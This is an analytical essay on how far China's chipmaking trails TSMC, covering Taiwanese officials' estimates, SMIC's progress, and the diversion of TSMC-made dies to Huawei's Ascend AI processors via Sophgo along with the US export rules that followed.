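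The minister's number is harder to reconstruct, because he named no yardstick. It can't be a backward lag, which was then about six years.

His mention of 2 nm suggests he was thinking of a forward lag. TSMC needed seven years to get from 7 nm to 2 nm, and it had EUV machines for most of that time. A follower without those machines might need a few more years, making ten or more in total, which would put Chinese 2 nm production in 2034 or later. This is an inference, but it's hard to see how else he could have got ten years from 2 nm.

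Read that way, Wu's estimate has held up fairly well. TSMC began mass production of 2 nm chips on schedule in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to its annual report, while SMIC's next step after 2024 fell short of 5 nm. Headlines presented the estimate as a description of the factories in 2024. By that reading it was too high, because TSMC wasn't yet selling 2 nm chips when he spoke.

The claim that Taiwan is ten years ahead may describe TSMC's prospects fairly, but not UMC's. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan National Science Council believes China is 10 years behind TSMC* notes that only TSMC and SMIC make leading-edge processors in Taiwan and China. UMC, Taiwan's second foundry, has stopped at about 14 nm and competes with Chinese companies that are expanding fast. Taiwan News reported that TrendForce expected China to have 39% of the world's mature-process capacity by 2027.

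Both Taiwanese reports of the exchange also mentioned a new Chinese DUV machine that could supposedly make 8 nm chips, a claim based on a misreading of a Chinese ministry's catalog. The 8 nm figure was the machine's overlay, meaning how closely it can line up one exposure with the last. The machine's resolution was 65 nm, well short of ASML's best DUV machines.

Both sides of this dispute had something to gain. TechanaLye sells teardowns, and a surprising result is good advertising. Wu's council runs the science parks where TSMC has its main fabs, and he was answering a member of his own party, with a chance to reassure voters. He is also an electrical engineer who spent his career on chip testing, so his opinion is worth more than most politicians'. But he gave the legislature a number and only one reason for it, and nobody can check how he worked out the number.

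### How long will the lead last?

Yeh Chun-hsien, who heads Taiwan's economic planning agency, the National Development Council, said on September 17, 2025, that he expected TSMC to keep its lead for another five to ten years (Chuang and Chan, *TSMC to maintain lead for next 5 to 10 years*). He linked this to demand for AI, which he said would keep TSMC's fabs full through 2026.

Some readers will take this as the same claim as Wu's, with a lower minimum. It isn't, because a lead's size and its remaining life are separate quantities. If a follower is L years behind and closes r years of the gap each year, it draws level after

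$$T = \frac{L}{r}$$

years. A rival five years behind that gains half a year annually needs ten years. A rival one year behind that gains a tenth of a year annually needs ten as well.

SMIC started making 14 nm chips in late 2019, four years after TSMC made comparable ones. Its two later processes, N+2 and N+3, each arrived five years after TSMC's equivalents. On that record, r is zero or slightly negative, so the formula gives no date for SMIC to catch up, and TSMC would keep its lead over China for as long as the pattern continued. Yeh's estimate of five to ten years therefore looks cautious if he meant China, but he may well have meant Samsung and Intel, which are closer to TSMC and can buy any machine they like.

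Yeh also has an interest in TSMC's success. He represents the state's National Development Fund on TSMC's board, as TSMC's *Board Structure* shows, and convenes the committee that manages the fund. The fund is TSMC's largest shareholder in its own right, with about 6% of the shares. Kung Ming-hsin, now the economy minister, held the same board seat before him, so when either man praises TSMC's prospects, he is speaking about a company he has helped oversee.

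In September 2026 Kuo Jyh-huei, who was economy minister until the summer of 2025, went further than Yeh and predicted that TSMC would keep its lead for ten years or more. He made the forecast in a university lecture that he then summarized on Facebook, Newtalk reported. Before entering government, Kuo built up Topco, a Taiwanese supplier of chipmaking materials. He attributes TSMC's lead not only to its process but also to nearby suppliers who react quickly, cost control, and customers' trust, which he compared to omakase, the Japanese custom of letting the chef choose the meal. Kuo made the forecast conditional on TSMC keeping all this up, and he didn't single out China.

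His argument about trust is strong against Samsung, which sells its own phones and chips in competition with its foundry customers. It is weaker against SMIC, because trust has little to do with Huawei's choice of foundry when American rules leave it no foreign option.

### After Huawei's announcement

In May 2026, Huawei claimed that by 2031 it would match the density of a 1.4 nm process. The claim seems not to have prompted new official estimates in Taipei, and Taiwanese reactions tended to dismiss it or focus on other subjects. The Taiwanese edition of the Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese Communist Party, published a scholar's view that the announcement was a political statement.

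Two weeks after the announcement, Liao (2026) surveyed TSMC's rivals in *Chip competition is getting fierce*, an article for the Taipei Times. Liao is a researcher at the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, a government-backed institute that Yeh used to run. Liao discusses Intel, Samsung and Japan's Rapidus at length and says Samsung could become the most credible challenger. The article mentions China only in part of one sentence, about its drive to strengthen its own supply chain, and doesn't mention SMIC or estimate how many years China trails. Liao's main worry is that chipmaking now depends on packaging and memory as well as the process node. Huawei is also betting on packaging.

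The only new figure came from Jensen Huang, the Taiwanese-born head of Nvidia, which is a TSMC customer. He called Huawei's method an innovation but said that TSMC's 3D packaging was ten years ahead, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In the site's view, he had misunderstood. It says that Huawei bonds its two layers with connections 1.5 micrometers apart, while TSMC's published roadmap reaches only 4.5 micrometers in 2029. If both figures are right and comparable, Huawei fits nine times as many connections into the same area and is ahead on that measure. Huang could still be right about experience, since TSMC has bonded chips for paying customers for years, but "ten years" describes the gap poorly if Huawei leads on an important measurement.

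### Burn Lin's dissent

Of the Taiwanese figures who have commented, Burn Lin has rated SMIC's chances highest. He ran lithography research at TSMC until 2015. In the early 2000s he persuaded the industry to put water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image, and SMIC now depends on the resulting immersion DUV machines. In October 2023, two months after Huawei's Mate 60 Pro went on sale, he told Bloomberg that SMIC should be able to reach 5 nm with ASML machines it already had. He thought the United States could not stop China from improving its chips, and he advised Washington to work on keeping its own lead in design.

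Lin has explained that making 5 nm chips without EUV needs at least fourfold patterning, which adds cost. He claims only that DUV machines can print them, and the engineering since then mostly supports him. SMIC's N+3 process got about halfway from 7 nm to 5 nm density with DUV alone, and STEEL Team and colleagues think a successor could go the rest of the way.

All of this is consistent with what the science minister said. If SMIC reaches true 5 nm in 2028, Lin will have been right, but SMIC will be eight years behind TSMC at that node and will still have to reach 3 nm and 2 nm. The two men differ more on what to do about the gap. Lin thinks controls on machines can't hold China back permanently, while a ten-year lead depends partly on those controls. Lin may favor a technology he helped create, but he has less reason than a minister to flatter TSMC.

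### What Taiwan does to protect the lead

Taiwan's government has acted as if the lead needs protecting. In June 2025, the economy ministry, then led by Kuo, added 601 organizations from several countries, including Huawei, SMIC and several of their subsidiaries, to its list of restricted buyers of strategic high-tech goods. Taiwanese companies have since needed a permit to sell them anything on the strategic-goods list.

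Taiwan's list changed little for TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, although some of its chips still reached Huawei through an intermediary, Sophgo. The list mattered more for Taiwan's smaller companies. In 2023 Bloomberg had found Taiwanese construction and chemicals businesses working on Huawei-linked fabs in Shenzhen. The list came six years after Washington blacklisted Huawei and more than four years after it blacklisted SMIC, so it suggests a wish to close gaps, and perhaps to please Washington, more than sudden alarm about SMIC's progress.

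People are harder to control than goods. SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong-song, spent 17 years at TSMC and then worked for Samsung before joining SMIC in 2017. SMIC went from 28 nm to 14 nm within about two years of his arrival, and to 7 nm a few years later. In 2021 Taiwan's labor ministry told recruiters to stop advertising Chinese chip jobs. In 2022 the legislature made economic espionage a crime punishable by up to 12 years in prison. In March 2025 the Investigation Bureau announced inquiries into 11 Chinese companies suspected of illegally poaching engineers. It accused SMIC of using a company registered in Samoa to set up in Taiwan and hire there while posing as a non-Chinese investor.

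These efforts are compatible with official confidence if that confidence is conditional. A ten-year forecast for SMIC depends on the company having to work out most of the next three nodes by itself, and a few dozen engineers who have already done so at TSMC could shorten that by years. Wu's council seems to see the danger. In December 2023, before he took charge, it published a list of technologies that Taiwan must keep from leaving, which included chipmaking at 14 nm and below, even though SMIC had been selling 14 nm chips for four years. The council was presumably trying to protect the knowledge of how to make those chips well and cheaply, which neither a launch date nor a teardown reveals.

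## How did TSMC respond when its chip was found in a Huawei AI processor, and what does the case show?

China can get TSMC's technology by hiring engineers or by obtaining the company's chips. By October 2024, Huawei had obtained many TSMC chips.

Huawei launched the Ascend 910, a processor for training AI, in 2019. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*, TSMC made the chip on N7+, a 7 nm-class process that uses EUV for some layers. TSMC stopped making it in September 2020, when the American rules took effect. Huawei then needed another manufacturer for the successor, the Ascend 910B, and was generally assumed to have turned to SMIC.

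In 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei 910B processor and found a die that TSMC had made. Bloomberg reported the finding on October 22. A later Tom's Hardware article, *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, repeated the earlier assumption that SMIC made the 910B.

### What TSMC said and did

TSMC had known about the problem for at least eleven days. A Taiwanese official told AFP that on October 11 TSMC discovered that chips it had made for a "specific customer" had ended up with Huawei. Fortune's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024) reports that TSMC stopped shipping to that customer and notified the American and Taiwanese authorities. Reuters' sources, cited by SiliconANGLE (2024), said that TSMC's disclosure followed TechInsights' finding, so the company probably learned of the problem from the teardown and not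 from its own checks.

In a public statement, TSMC called itself "a law-abiding company" and said it "has not supplied to Huawei since mid-September 2020". It said it had "proactively communicated" with the US Commerce Department and was not aware of being the subject of any investigation.

None of this denies that TSMC made the die. If "supplied" means "sold to", the statement is true even if every 910B contained TSMC silicon, because TSMC had sold the dies to someone else. Huawei similarly told Bloomberg that it hadn't "produced any chips via TSMC" since the 2020 rules took effect. According to *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip*, Huawei also said it had never launched the 910B, even though a Canadian laboratory had just dismantled one.

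According to another account that week, more flattering to TSMC, Huawei had tried to order the 910B through a proxy, and TSMC had spotted the attempt and refused. Li also wrote that TSMC had reported a suspicious order resembling the AI processor. A refusal can't be the whole story, since Taiwan's economy ministry said that shipments to the customer ended on October 11. Perhaps TSMC filled the earlier orders and refused a later one.

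Reuters soon identified the customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, citing two sources who said it had ordered a chip matching the one in the 910B. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024) notes that it was unclear how the chip had reached Huawei. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* reports that Sophgo began in 2020 as a spin-off from Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining chips, and that the two share a co-founder, Micree Zhan. The ministry had described the unnamed customer as an "old client" from before the September 2020 deadline, but Sophgo would have been only months old by then, unless the relationship began with Bitmain.

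Sophgo denied ever having a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and said it had obeyed all relevant laws, including American export controls. It had also given TSMC a detailed report to prove this. The denial is hard to reconcile with the match. A die designed for Huawei's processor has little use anywhere else, so if Sophgo ordered it, Sophgo presumably knew whose it was. An unknown middleman might explain how the chips reached Huawei, but not why Sophgo would have ordered a die designed for Huawei's processor.

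### What a foundry can see

A foundry receives a layout file of the shapes to print on each layer of the chip. Software checks that the shapes follow the rules of the process, such as the minimum distance between two wires. The foundry then orders the masks, processes the wafers and, some months later, ships them to the customer or a packaging company. Other firms usually cut up the wafers, package the dies and solder them to circuit boards. If Huawei's engineers draw a die and another company submits the file, pays the bills and passes on the wafers, Huawei's name need not appear in the foundry's records.

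TSMC defended itself in its annual report for 2025, writing that its place in the supply chain limits what it can know about who uses its chips, so it cannot fully ensure that nobody diverts them. It added that export controls often depend on performance features that a foundry may be unable to verify for itself.

That second point has some force. Since October 2023 the main American threshold for data-center chips has been a "total processing performance" of 4,800, which is roughly the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. A commonly quoted speed for the 910B is 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives

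$$320 \times 16 = 5{,}120$$

and puts it over the limit. But speed depends partly on how fast the owner runs the chip, and a layout file doesn't settle that. A customer could declare a lower speed.

A foundry can still learn a lot about a chip from its design. It knows the size of the die, and an engineer who looks at the layout can recognize rows of identical computing cores and the connections for high-bandwidth memory. TSMC could also compare the design with the original Ascend 910, which it had made. Shilov reports in *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* that Sophgo's chip closely resembled the 910. Redrawing a design for another process changes the shapes on most layers, so if the new die used a different 7 nm process, an automatic comparison could have missed a likeness that a person might have caught.

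Sophgo developed its own AI chips, so an order for an AI die wasn't suspicious in itself. But Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters in 2025 that TSMC should not have made the die for any company headquartered in China, given what it was designed for. His objection seems right, because TSMC could have refused the order without knowing that Huawei was involved.

### What Washington did next

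Within weeks, the Commerce Department sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop shipping certain AI chips of 7 nm or below to Chinese customers from November 11, according to a November 2024 Reuters report.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, followed with a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule reversed the burden of proof. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that foundries must now presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below is a restricted data-center chip. They can overcome the presumption if Washington has approved or authorized the chip's designer, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

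The transistor count doesn't depend on the customer's honesty. It is the density of the process multiplied by the area of silicon in the package. For one of the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C, which are of the 910B type, at the density of TSMC's first 7 nm process, it comes to

$$91 \text{ million} \times 665 \approx 60 \text{ billion}$$

That is twice the limit, so this rule would have caught Sophgo's order no matter what Sophgo said about it. A 118 mm² phone chip would pass, but so would a 300 mm² AI chip, and a designer can link many of those together.

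The same week, Washington put Sophgo on the Entity List. It evidently didn't believe the denial.

TSMC's own legal position took longer to become clear. In October 2024, one of SiliconANGLE's sources expected an investigation "related" to TSMC but not centered on it. By April 2025, Reuters was reporting that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The tone of TSMC's annual reports also changed. In its report for 2024, the company blamed possible diversion on business partners and "third parties intent on evasion" (in translation). A year later, it wrote of "customers and third parties" and warned that if a customer's chip turned out to need a license, the authorities could hold TSMC itself in violation. In both reports, it said it had been giving the authorities information and documents since October 2024. The later report, from spring 2026, discloses no penalty or settlement, and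 the only major legal case it describes is a patent dispute.

Washington tightened the foundry rule again on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer isn't approved or authorized, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. Some Chinese companies had been getting independent packaging firms to confirm that their chips were exempt, according to 박's *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (2026). In response to the change, TSMC halted some Chinese orders at 16 nm and below until the customers obtain American licenses. It said it knew of the rules and would comply. The Straits Times, in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), expects the change to confine Chinese designers mostly to 28 nm and 40 nm.

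The new rule also affects phone chips, though nobody suspects they are used to train AI models. An industry source told the Financial Times that Washington would probably license them, but that the delays could disrupt production. The rule therefore also burdens Chinese customers that had no part in the Sophgo affair.

### How many dies Huawei obtained

The lowest of the well-known estimates comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In March 2025 it wrote that unnamed government officials had told it that TSMC made more than two million 910B dies and that Huawei had them all. Heim's estimate, which Reuters published a month later, was nearly three million, and the research firm SemiAnalysis has used 2.9 million. None of these figures is a public count from shipping records.

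The reported penalty is roughly consistent with the estimates of two to three million good dies, although both may come from the same officials. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 dies of this size. If TSMC's process had 0.1 defects per square centimeter, about half of them would work, or 41 per wafer. Two to three million good dies would then take 49,000 to 73,000 wafers, worth roughly $500 million to $700 million at $10,000 each. American law allows a penalty of up to twice the value of the transactions, so the maximum here would be $1 billion to $1.5 billion.

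Huawei was still using TSMC's dies a year after TSMC cut Sophgo off. In October 2025, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* reported that TechInsights had examined several samples of the Ascend 910C, which combines two dies, and concluded that TSMC had made the dies. The samples also contained older high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Zuhair's *Huawei Is Still Reportedly Sourcing Chips From TSMC* says TSMC responded to an earlier, similar claim about the 910C by repeating that it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. The dies TechInsights found need not have come from new shipments, since three million dies are enough for 1.5 million 910Cs before packaging losses.

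### What this implies for China's lag

The case suggests that people had overrated SMIC. They had taken the 910B as evidence that SMIC could make big AI dies in quantity, but at least some of those dies came from Taiwan. When Mark Liu told shareholders in June 2024 that Huawei couldn't catch up, TSMC was apparently still making Huawei's AI dies without knowing it. The case also makes comparisons of finished products less reliable, because anyone who measured China's lag by comparing an Ascend 910B or 910C with an Nvidia processor may have been comparing two chips made by TSMC.

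However, the case doesn't show that SMIC was unable to make such dies, because Huawei had good reason to prefer TSMC's even if SMIC could. At the defect density assumed earlier for SMIC, a wafer would yield only about 11 working dies of this size. Huawei would then need some 230,000 SMIC wafers for 2.5 million good dies, compared with about 60,000 from TSMC. SMIC's advanced lines also had to make Huawei's phone chips. It made sense for Huawei to stockpile TSMC's dies because SMIC's would have been scarce and expensive, and Huawei could have lost access to TSMC's at any moment.

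The Sophgo affair does not change the backward lag. The five-year gap between TSMC's 7 nm process and SMIC's N+2 is based on phone processors, and nobody disputes that SMIC made those. But the estimate of how many AI processors SMIC could supply in 2023 and 2024 has to come down.

Huawei's 2026 production is a better test, because the stockpile can't account for all of it. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascend processors, which at two dies each would use three million dies. That equals the largest estimate of the stockpile, which Huawei had already been drawing on for two years. Huawei also can't build the Ascend 950 from leftover 910B dies, because the 950's dies are smaller. If Epoch AI is right that SMIC makes them, SMIC can now produce AI dies in volume, at least at that size. But observers also attributed the 910B to SMIC until a teardown showed they were wrong.
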